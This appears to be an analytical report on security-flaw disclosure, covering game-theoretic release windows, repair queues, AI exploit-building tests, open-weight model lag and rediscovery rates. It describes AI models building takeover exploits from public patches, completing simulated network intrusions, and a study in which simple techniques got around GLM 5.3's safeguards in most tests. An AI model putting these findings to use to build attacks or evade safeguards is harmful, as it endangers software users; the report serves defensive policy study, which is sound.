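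The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus the cost of delay:

lab's payoff = −(damage from attacks) − 0.05 × (defender's actions) − 0.05 × (weeks of withholding).

When the attacker and defender always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the attack frequency drops to 0.26 and the defender's welfare rises to −9.47.

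The table shows why a small lead can matter. If both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit about three weeks before the defender ships a patch. If the attacker uses Opus 4.6 instead, the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready, so some systems are already patched when attacks begin.

The paper attributes the Red Queen's race to the defender's longer list of steps, but its own estimates suggest that unequal improvement across the steps explains it better. With GPT-4o, the defender finishes first on average despite having more steps, and the attacker takes the lead only with Opus 4.5. Doubling every success rate would halve the time both sides spend on finding, building and testing, however many steps each has. The attacker pulled ahead because exploit building improved more than sixfold across the five AI models, while patch testing improved about threefold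 and installation stayed at the fixed rate of 11% a week that the paper assumes.

For the release of Mythos Preview with two flaws, the lab's best window is 24 weeks. This reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, but lowers the lab's payoff by 0.05 per week, or 1.2 in total. Anthropic did give selected partners early access to this model, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

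### How far the result can be trusted

Landolt and colleagues checked in two ways how much their conclusion depends on the estimated success rates. The first was the Morris method, which changes one input at a time from many starting points and measures how much the result changes. Patch testing and patch writing had the most influence on both attack success and the defender's welfare, and working backwards from a patch had the least. This suggests that tools for testing patches would help more than tools for finding flaws, at least for a defender in this model. The effect of each input also varied about as much as its average size, so it depended heavily on the values of the other inputs.

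Next, they replaced the single estimates with ranges. For each new generation, they drew 150 random sets of success rates, with a spread equal to the panel's disagreement, and solved the game again for each set. These runs used only one flaw.

| New model, with the attacker one generation behind | Draws in which a pre-release was best | Median window | 10th to 90th percentile | Reduction in attacks |
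|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 8 to 36 | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 9 to 25 | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 2 to 15 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 9 to 15 | 23% |

This is a good way to carry uncertainty through a model, because it shows how the decision changes as well as the inputs. Here the choice to have a pre-release window is much more stable than the window's best length, which for Opus 4.6 could be two weeks or fifteen weeks.

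The 95% is the share of draws in which a pre-release of Mythos Preview was best, assuming everything else in the model is correct. It is not the probability that a pre-release was the right decision. The draws also treat the success rates as independent, although a panel that overestimates an AI model's skill at finding flaws will probably overestimate its skill at exploiting them too. And because the old and new AI models get separate draws, the new one may be worse than the old one in some draws, which could explain why the smallest improvement, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, has the lowest share.

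All of these draws used the same number of flaws, although that number has a large effect. For Mythos Preview, going from one flaw to two doubles the preferred window from 12 weeks to 24. The game has at most three flaws because the calculation would otherwise become too large. A real pre-release can turn up hundreds, and the table doesn't show how long the window should be in that case.

The cost of delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values on an invented example and chose 0.05 from the band in which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. Some pre-release therefore already looked best at the cost they picked. They report that a pre-release of Mythos Preview also remained best at the other costs they examined, though its length changed. A 24-week delay adds 3.48 units of welfare before the cost of delay is subtracted,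 so it is better than immediate public release only if each week costs less than 0.145, about three times the assumed figure. The assumed figure covers only the lab's own cost. A planner would also count the loss to people who could have used the model for medicine or teaching in the meantime.

Installation may be too fast in the model. The 11% installation rate comes from an average repair time of about 63 days in the software industry. But if systems install the patch at a steady pace and all have it after 63 days, the average wait is only about half that. Slower installation would raise the damage under every policy, but its effect on the best window is hard to guess without solving the game again.

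The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker stays a full generation behind until the lab chooses to release its model. A rival lab may release a similar model, or someone may steal this one. Suppose that attackers take 26 weeks on average to catch up and that, while they are still behind, their chance of catching up is the same each week. The chance that they are still behind at the end of a 24-week window is 40%, and the defender's lead lasts about 16 weeks on average. If the average catch-up time is 13 weeks, the lead lasts about 11. The lab would bear the full 24-week delay in either case, so it should probably choose a shorter window or end it early once attackers have caught up. Assuming that a single defender receives the model on the first day is also generous, since a real pre-release reaches only some defenders and the rest have to wait.

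### When repairs fall behind

A defender with a head start can still find more flaws than it can repair. The queue model in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (June 2026), by Faghani, gives the point at which this happens. New code keeps adding undiscovered flaws to a company's systems, discovery moves them into the queue, and the repair team takes out a limited number each week. The queue stays under control only as long as

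θ × k × λ × U < μ,

where U is the number of undiscovered flaws, λ is the weekly chance of finding each one without AI, k is how many times faster AI makes discovery, θ is the share of findings that need a repair, and μ is the number of repairs the team can do in a week.

In another example with invented numbers, a company has 1,000 undiscovered flaws that all need repairs. Its programmers add 5 flaws a week, people find 0.5% of the undiscovered flaws a week, which is also 5, and the team can repair 10 a week. The queue of repairs grows only if AI more than doubles the speed of discovery. If AI makes discovery eight times faster, 40 reports arrive in the first week and the queue grows by about 30.

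The queue eventually stops growing because discovery uses up the stock of existing flaws. It peaks at about 500 after 11 months and takes more than three years to clear. In the long run, the team has to handle only the 5 new flaws added each week, which is within its capacity. If programmers start adding more than 10 a week, perhaps because AI helps them write more code, the queue never clears.

If the team handles reports in order, then after about five weeks, well before the peak, a new report will wait more than 90 days for a fix. A 90-day deadline, the industry norm, would then make flaws public before anyone has started to fix them. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the deadline makes a reluctant maker hurry, but it cannot speed up a team that is already working at full capacity.

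Faghani assumes that an overloaded team sorts reports less well, and divides exposure to attack by a measure of sorting quality, 1/(1 + γ(L − 1)). L is the ratio of incoming reports to the number the team can assess, and γ is how badly overload affects its judgement. If γ is 1 and there are twice as many reports as the team can assess, quality halves and exposure doubles, in addition to the effect of the longer queue.

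Faghani then simulated an attack spreading through a company with 260 connected systems and found that faster discovery led to more damage. The result rests on synthetic data and is largely explained by the assumption that attackers can exploit only flaws in the queue. Because an undiscovered flaw does no harm in this simulation, finding it before an attacker does brings no benefit. The paper's advice on handling overload is also less well supported than it sounds. Faghani writes that dividing a network into separate parts can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repairs, especially when a few central systems connect all the others. But in the simulation of such a network, with discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity left a lower risk score (0.66) than weakening the connections by 60% (0.83).

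Finding more flaws lowers security only if reports arrive faster than the team can repair the flaws and the extra reports add more danger than the early discoveries remove. A private report does not by itself make a flaw easier to attack, but it becomes dangerous if it leaks, delays the repair of something worse, or becomes public at a deadline while still in the queue. A finder with hundreds of AI-generated reports can avoid much of this danger by sending the most serious ones first, at a rate the team can handle, and by starting each report's disclosure period only when it is sent. Others may still discover the flaws described in the reports held back.

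## What controlled tests show attackers could do

The models above rely on an assumption about how quickly an attacker can turn a flaw into an exploit. Controlled tests can replace part of that assumption with a measurement. In a capability test, a particular person or an AI model working alone gets a tool, a budget and a target, and the testers record how often the attempt succeeds. The result shows only what is possible under those conditions, not whether anyone will try such an attack, whom they would target, or whether they would get caught.

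A successful test proves that the task is possible with that tool and budget, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because the testers may have stopped too early or used the tool badly. For example, nobody could exploit the PHP flaw in 2024, but that did not prove that exploiting it was impossible.

### Crashes and takeovers

Crashing a program shows that someone has found a flaw and can trigger it, but a crash rarely gives an attacker anything worth stealing. An exploit that takes over the program is much harder to build. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built from 41 old flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. All the large language models (LLMs, the kind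 of AI behind chatbots) in the test could reach or trigger the flaws. On the standard set-up, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fully took over that component, using 21 of the 41 flaws.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of an attacker's work an AI model can do from a fresh patch. They work for Anthropic and switched off the safeguards that normally limit such use. For Firefox, they took 18 recent patches to the browser's JavaScript engine. Each model saw what the developers had changed, but not their test for the flaw, and had no internet access. For Windows, they took 21 flaws from January and February 2026 that let someone with an ordinary account gain full control of the machine. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private, so the models worked from the finished program. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

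| Target | AI model | Flaws it used to crash the target | Takeover exploits it built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine (18 flaws) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Firefox engine (18 flaws) | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Windows (21 flaws) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Windows (21 flaws) | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

The two AI models were nearly equal at causing crashes but far apart at achieving takeovers, so a finder who looked only at crashes would badly overestimate attackers who had Opus 4.8. The older models did worse still on Firefox. Opus 4.5 could crash it with only two of the flaws, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one exploit each.

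Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These times count the fastest of three attempts and assume the attempts run side by side. An attacker who had started when the fix appeared in Mozilla's public code would have had an exploit about 18 days before the repaired browser was available. On Windows, the 18 crashes took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in usage fees. The eight takeovers cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. A 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, found that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. In the expected-harm model above, a delay w of five weeks fits that older figure, but an attacker with Mythos Preview could bring w close to zero.

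The study did not test whether a lone operator can now do this with "no specialized expertise", as Xiao and colleagues conclude. Specialists had prepared the code, the test machines and the checking tools, and no beginner took part. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine by itself, without the rest of the browser's protections. Each sample contains only one kind of flaw, so 8 out of 21 is a poor estimate for Windows patches in general. Even for flaws of the same kind, a sample this small is compatible with a success rate from about 18% to 62%.

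### Checking a defender's assumption

Microsoft publishes ratings of how likely flaws are to be exploited, which help customers decide what to patch first. It had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview could crash Windows with 13 of those 14, and with 5 of the 7 rated higher. The ratings were therefore not a useful guide to which flaws the AI model could trigger.

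The evidence on takeovers is thinner. Xiao and colleagues report one for a flaw that Microsoft rated "unlikely" to be exploited, but they do not give the ratings of the flaws behind the other seven exploits. A likelihood rating also depends on what attackers choose to do. A laboratory exploit can show that a flaw is easier to exploit than a defender thought, but not that Microsoft misjudged attackers' choices. Xiao and colleagues argue that the ratings reflect the abilities of human researchers and may have to change as comparable AI models spread.

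### From one component to a whole browser

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3 on complete versions of Firefox. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. It worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and built attacks on six Firefox releases. The attacks could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded, and each cost about $1,000 in computing to build.

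A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that each attack took between 12 and 48 hours. All six also relied on another, unpublished flaw, which GLM 5.3 found anew each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The six successes are therefore not fully independent, because fixing that flaw earlier would have interfered with all of them. But if one AI model keeps finding the same hidden flaw, separate attackers who use that model may well find it too.

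A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000, so the cost of attacking one product can be a poor guide to the cost of attacking another, even when both are web browsers. The failure does not prove that Chrome is safe, because a better AI model might succeed. Mythos Preview did take over Chrome's JavaScript engine in the earlier test, but that is not a takeover of the whole browser.

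### A network without defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what an AI model can do once it is inside a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack, from first exploration to full control of the network, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

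The simulated network had no active defenders and few of the security tools that companies often use, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

Suppose that each of the 32 steps carries a 1% chance that defenders notice the intruder and throw them out. The chance of completing every step unnoticed is then 0.99³², or 72%, which would reduce a 30% success rate to about 22%. With a 5% chance of detection per step, the success rate would be about 6%, and with 10% it would be about 1%. These detection rates are invented, and an AI model might set off fewer alarms if it had a reason to be careful. But anyone using this test to estimate the success of attacks on a bank would have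 to get the detection rate from elsewhere, and the estimate would depend mostly on that rate.

The test may also understate what attackers could do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and performance was still rising at that limit. The AI model also improved. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that rise could be luck, but the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no AI model had done before. AISI has since begun building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder, a website that covers AI.

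### Novices in a laboratory

An AI model can carry out most of the work itself in software, but in biology a person still has to handle the cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters off, while the other could use only the internet.

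The main measure was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant: the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the data are compatible with AI cutting it to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

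The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. Less demanding measures leaned towards a benefit. A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), although this difference was not quite significant either. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which Hong and colleagues devised after seeing how few people had finished, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lack of a significant difference is thus compatible with a modest benefit, but the large increase that the researchers had planned for looks unlikely.

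These results cannot be applied to trained biologists. The AI models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, which a novice may not notice. An expert could spot the errors, ask better questions and use the parts that were right. But experts might also need less help, so the trial does not show whether they would benefit more or less than novices. Experts are also more likely than novices to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

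The participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the null result may not hold for later AI models. Progress in software attacks may not carry over to biology, but it shows how quickly a null result can go out of date. The number of Firefox flaws that an AI model could trigger rose from 2 with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 14 with Mythos Preview, announced the following April.

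The group without AI provides some evidence about publication itself. Its members had eight weeks, a working laboratory and almost everything on the public internet, but 93% of them did not complete the core tasks, so written knowledge was not enough for most novices. Outside the trial, they would also have had to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, though they could have studied in the evenings, which the rules forbade.

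### How far open-weight models trail

Controlled access stops working once people can download the AI model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The time open-weight models take to match restricted ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a restricted capability stays unavailable to most attackers.

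Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with the same test scores and comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the same model with American ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of security tests to estimate the lag for GLM 5.3, released in August. *SoK*, a survey by Lbath and colleagues, combined several kinds of evidence.

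| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on security tests | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM 5.3 and earlier closed models on an index | 6 to 7 months |
| *SoK* | GLM 5.3 and Mythos Preview on building exploits | 4 months |
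| *SoK* | Open and closed models on 12 benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |
| *SoK* | First expert-level discovery of flaws in real software | At most about 14 months |

The 14-month figure is an upper bound because it ends at the first documented use of an open-weight model, and someone may have used one earlier without reporting it. Most of the other differences come from the choice of tests. GLM 5.3 is four months behind on building exploits but six to seven months behind on Barry's broader index. It succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts to build exploits, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A finder worried about exploits should use the four-month lag.

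The lag has also been shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. It warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at that level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, and GLM 5.3 came out about three months later.

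Open-weight models are often cheaper too. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model got less far through the attack, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What the lag means for an embargo

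Suppose that a restricted AI model finds a flaw that neither people nor older AI models would have found. Secrecy protects users best until attackers have an AI model that is just as good. The time left is

catch-up time − time between the restricted model's release and the finding.

With a catch-up time of four months, or about 120 days, a flaw found on day 30 has about 90 days left. A standard 90-day disclosure deadline would leave none of them for installing the fix. If half of users need 27 days to install it, as with the silent updates mentioned earlier, the maker would have to release the fix within about 63 days to protect half of them in time, or within about 183 days if the catch-up time were eight months. A four-month catch-up time gives no protection for a flaw found on day 120, however quickly the finder reports it. The 24-week pre-release that looked best in Landolt and colleagues'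 game would have outlasted the actual lead over GLM 5.3 by more than a month.

When the lag ends, the rate at which secret flaws are rediscovered starts to rise, perhaps steeply for popular software and hardly at all for obscure programs. The flaws don't all become known at once, because someone still has to point the new model at the right code and pay for the search. Recorded attacks have not yet sped up to match the test results. An embargo may therefore remain useful after attackers catch up, particularly if the software's maker is close to a fix. It may also fail much sooner if an insider leaks the finding or if an older AI model could already have found the flaw.

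The lag protects a secret only while the fix is also secret. With a visible patch, GLM 5.3 needed at most two days to attack Firefox. In Xiao and colleagues' sample, the median wait between a public fix and the release containing it was 19 days. For open-source software, the embargo in effect ends when the repaired code becomes public, even if the maker has announced nothing. Makers can shorten the dangerous period by publishing the code and the update as close together as testing allows.

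These lags apply to attacks on software. AISI cautions against using its tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities, and someone with a dual-use finding in biology or cryptography has no comparable measurement to use when setting an embargo.

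## What records show about rediscovery and attacks after disclosure

Anyone who keeps a flaw secret is relying on nobody else finding it. Three studies of older software tried to measure how often someone else does, and their estimates range from about 6% to 20%.

### Three older estimates of rediscovery

In its security bulletins, Microsoft credits the people who report each flaw. Using the bulletins published between 2002 and 2004, Ozment (2005) found in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that just under 8% of the flaws had two or more independent finders.

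Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rarer data for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the American research institute RAND. A private group gave them information on more than 200 zero-day flaws and exploits from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that other people found and made public about 5.7% of these a year, the rate that *SoK* cites. For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that at least two parties find 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year.

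These figures measure different things. Ozment's 8% covers however long Microsoft took to fix each flaw, so it is not a yearly rate. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if it became public. None of the three studies could include cases where a spy agency or criminal found the same flaw and kept quiet, so all of them probably underestimate rediscovery by an unknown amount.

The samples differ even more than the definitions. Developers' bug records contain many flaws that common tools find easily, while a group that collects exploits wants flaws that will stay secret. In the earlier example of 10,000 flaws, the average flaw had a 1% chance of discovery in a year, but the 200 easiest had a 25% chance and the rest only about 0.5%. Half of all finds come from those 200, so the average yearly chance of discovery among newly found flaws is about 13%.

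Suppose a group keeps these newly found flaws secret for five years. By then, others will have found most of the easy ones, and the average chance of rediscovery for the rest falls to about 5% a year. So the same program, searched in the same way, can produce a rate close to that of Herr and colleagues when the flaws are new and close to RAND's five years later.

The gap is especially wide for short embargoes. At the RAND collection's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within 90 days is 1.4%. Among the Android flaws that Herr and colleagues studied, about 20% had a second finder within 90 days. The better starting estimate comes from whichever sample the flaw resembles more. A flaw found on the first day of running a popular tool is more like the Android flaws, while one that took a specialist months to find is more like those in the RAND collection.

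In the expected-harm model above, coordinated disclosure did less harm than secrecy when the rediscovery rate was above about 3.5% a year. RAND's rate is slightly higher than that, and Herr and colleagues' is far higher. But all three studies predate AI models that can find flaws in real software, so they are now mainly useful as history.

### The PHP collision

PHP2Shell is the best-documented collision of 2026. *SoK* counts three parties that reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. *PHP2Shell: Multiparty Disclosure, Same As It Ever Was* (Moussouris, 2026) lists the August reports from Calif and Wiz, and one from OpenAI on 18 September with further routes of attack. At RAND's rediscovery rate, the chance that any outsider would discover the flaw in the 71 days between Calif's report and the fix was only about 1.1%.

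The number of independent discoveries is less clear. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote that OpenAI and Wiz "later verified" Calif's find, which would mean that neither rediscovered it. But Wiz says it worked independently of Calif and OpenAI, so the most reasonable count is one independent rediscovery.

One rediscovery in 71 days is a rate of about five a year, but that would be a very poor forecast for other flaws. PHP2Shell became famous partly because several teams had found it. A fair estimate would also have to include the many flaws that only one person found in 2026 and that never got this attention.

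The count also depends on what it means to find a flaw. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Kirov, an engineer on a 2024 audit of PHP, says his team reported two problems in the same part of the code. The team could reliably crash PHP and suspected something worse, but had limited time and filed the problem as a way to knock a server offline. If finding the defect is enough, it was discovered in 2024 and again in 2026, but if a discovery requires a working takeover, the first was in August 2026. The first definition suits a maker deciding what to repair, while a finder worried about attacks needs the second.

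Rediscovery also becomes much easier once somebody knows where to look. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software supplier Chainguard, said that one researcher's remark about an upcoming PHP flaw was enough for his team to find the flaws the same night, using a leading AI model. Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." She contrasts this with 2008, when Dan Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about a flaw in the internet's address system. The details stayed private for 13 days after the patches came out, until a security company published them by accident.

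This weakens the case for announcing that a flaw exists while withholding the method. The announcement can raise the chance of rediscovery from a few per cent a year to near certainty within days, at least if it names the product and good AI models can find the flaw. Linux's maintainers go further and, according to *SoK*, now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. That is sensible for a bug an AI model finds on its first pass, but probably too pessimistic for one that also required weeks of expert work.

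### Attempts during the embargo

Attackers may have been among those who rediscovered the flaws. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the fix, in addition to those on 17 October mentioned earlier. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that one company's decoy servers, which exist only to attract and record attacks, received the first suspicious request late on 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked that day, so this request is weak evidence of independent discovery.

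Only nine internet addresses sent OffSeq's decoys such requests in the first 48 hours. The decoys imitate real servers, so it is impossible to tell from the logs whether an attempt would have worked. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business also saw attempts before disclosure and was unsure whether they would succeed on real systems. Syed and Khan add that the evidence gives no grounds for saying that the attackers used AI.

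Chainguard acted on these uncertain reports. It had received the patch under embargo and released it more than six hours before the agreed time, and Lorenc gave the attacks as the reason. The PHP Foundation objected that its team had found no working public exploit, and Barnes (2026) argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports of early exploitation did not withstand scrutiny. Some of the requests may have come from defenders, since firms inside the embargo were preparing protections and may have tested them.

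The attempts of 17 October are therefore poor evidence for a rediscovery rate. They are more useful for judging the embargo, which protects users less once attackers know about the flaw, whether they discovered it or heard about it from someone else.

### More people are finding flaws

CVE records, the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws, often credit the finder. These credits offer a clue about whether rediscovery is becoming more common, which one collision cannot show. *SoK* counted 10,326 different finders between January and October 2026, compared with 3,987 in the same months of 2025. People or organisations not credited before received 70% of the 2026 credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%.

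This shows that many more people can now find flaws, but it does not measure how often two of them find the same flaw. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and an experienced researcher who uses a new name counts as a newcomer. Few records name the tool used, so nobody can tell how many newcomers used AI.

The number of new records was 2.3 times as high as a year earlier. If people searched the same stock of flaws at random, and each flaw's chance of discovery rose by the same factor, RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year would rise to roughly 13%. The true rate would be lower if much of the increase in records came from code that nobody had checked before, and higher if thousands of people ran the same few AI models on the same popular programs. In the earlier model, a rate of 13% is enough to favour either immediate publication or coordinated disclosure over secrecy.

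### Attacks before and after disclosure

Publishing a flaw gives it to attackers who had not found it. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) measured what happened after disclosure, using records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They searched these records for the first appearance of malicious files that researchers had since linked to particular flaws. If a file appeared before its flaw became public, somebody had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

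"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and most hit only a few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

The 312 days may be an underestimate, because a zero-day that nobody notices cannot enter the sample. The method also misses attackers who used a different file that no researcher later identified. Some of the growth in attacks after disclosure surely comes from criminals who read the announcement, but defenders are also more likely to notice and publish a flaw when attacks on it are already spreading. Harm may also have grown less than the 100,000-fold increase in attacks, since early attackers may have chosen the most valuable targets and later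 ones may have met many computers with the patch installed.

A finder also needs to know whether it matters how a flaw becomes public. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used attacks recorded by companies' intrusion detection systems to compare full disclosure with limited disclosure, their name for coordinated disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more companies, but the total number of attacks did not change.

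Earlier attacks still do more harm because fewer users have installed a fix. In the expected-harm model, full disclosure would mainly shorten w, the attackers' delay. This effect was larger in periods when people disclosed many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. If that still holds, full disclosure has become more dangerous in 2026.

However, finders did not choose between full and limited disclosure at random. Someone may publish everything because the maker ignored a warning, in which case the fix would have been late anyway. An intrusion detection system also records only the attacks it recognises, and full disclosure helps defenders write the rules to detect them. Some of the apparent speed of attacks after full disclosure could therefore come from faster detection.

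### A decade of public records

Both studies describe attackers who worked without AI. *SoK* looks for a change since then in 304,028 CVE records published between 2018 and the end of October 2026. Lbath and colleagues dated attacks by when CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited flaws, and dated exploits by the first published attack code they found in three kinds of public collection.

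The number of disclosure records more than doubled, from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share of flaws rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, and it also rose when Lbath and colleagues compared only the same publishers and the same types of flaw. Where the researchers could date the code, reports of serious flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025.

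The records do not show how much of this is due to AI. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool at all. Records that makers and projects filed about their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for records from outsiders such as bug bounty programmes. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far. But attackers do not file CVE records, so the comparison covers only people who publish what they find.

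The attacks show no such jump. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend. The median time to public exploit code rose from one or two days between 2020 and 2025 to five days in 2026.

The 2026 figures stop with records published in mid-July, to leave time for attacks on each flaw to appear. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, came out in August. The steady median therefore covers a period when few attackers could have had a model that good, and it provides almost no evidence about the months since.

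The median would also stay the same if attackers exploited twice as many flaws at the same speed as before, even though the harm would double. The median is too imprecise to show differences of hours, because CISA waits for reliable evidence before it lists a flaw. Two flaws first attacked one hour and one day after their records appeared could both be listed on the third day.

### How a time to exploit can be negative

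Other measurements show a sharp fall in the time to exploit. *SoK* cites figures from the security firm Mandiant on how long after a patch the first known attack came. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019 but only 5 for 2023, and Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, or a week before the patch. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports another series, based on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits.

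| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK*, attacks | CVE record | CISA lists the flaw, if within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days each year, 2022 to 2026 |
| *SoK*, exploit code | CVE record | First public exploit code | Median of 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025, 5 days in 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 in 2023, about −7 in 2025 |
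| Mayoral-Vilches | Disclosure | Exploit | Median of 771 days in 2018, 68 in 2021, 5.3 in 2023, 0 in 2025 |

An attack that comes before the patch counts as a negative number of days. If attackers exploit three flaws 3, 5 and 10 days after their patches, and a fourth 46 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days and the median is 4 days. One long zero-day attack is enough to produce Mandiant's figure for 2025, even though the other three flaws are consistent with the median in *SoK*.

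The two results can both be right, because Mandiant's mean would fall if investigators came across more zero-days, even if nobody had become faster at turning a patch into an exploit. The fall from 63 days to 5 happened before AI models were finding flaws in real software, so it needs another explanation.

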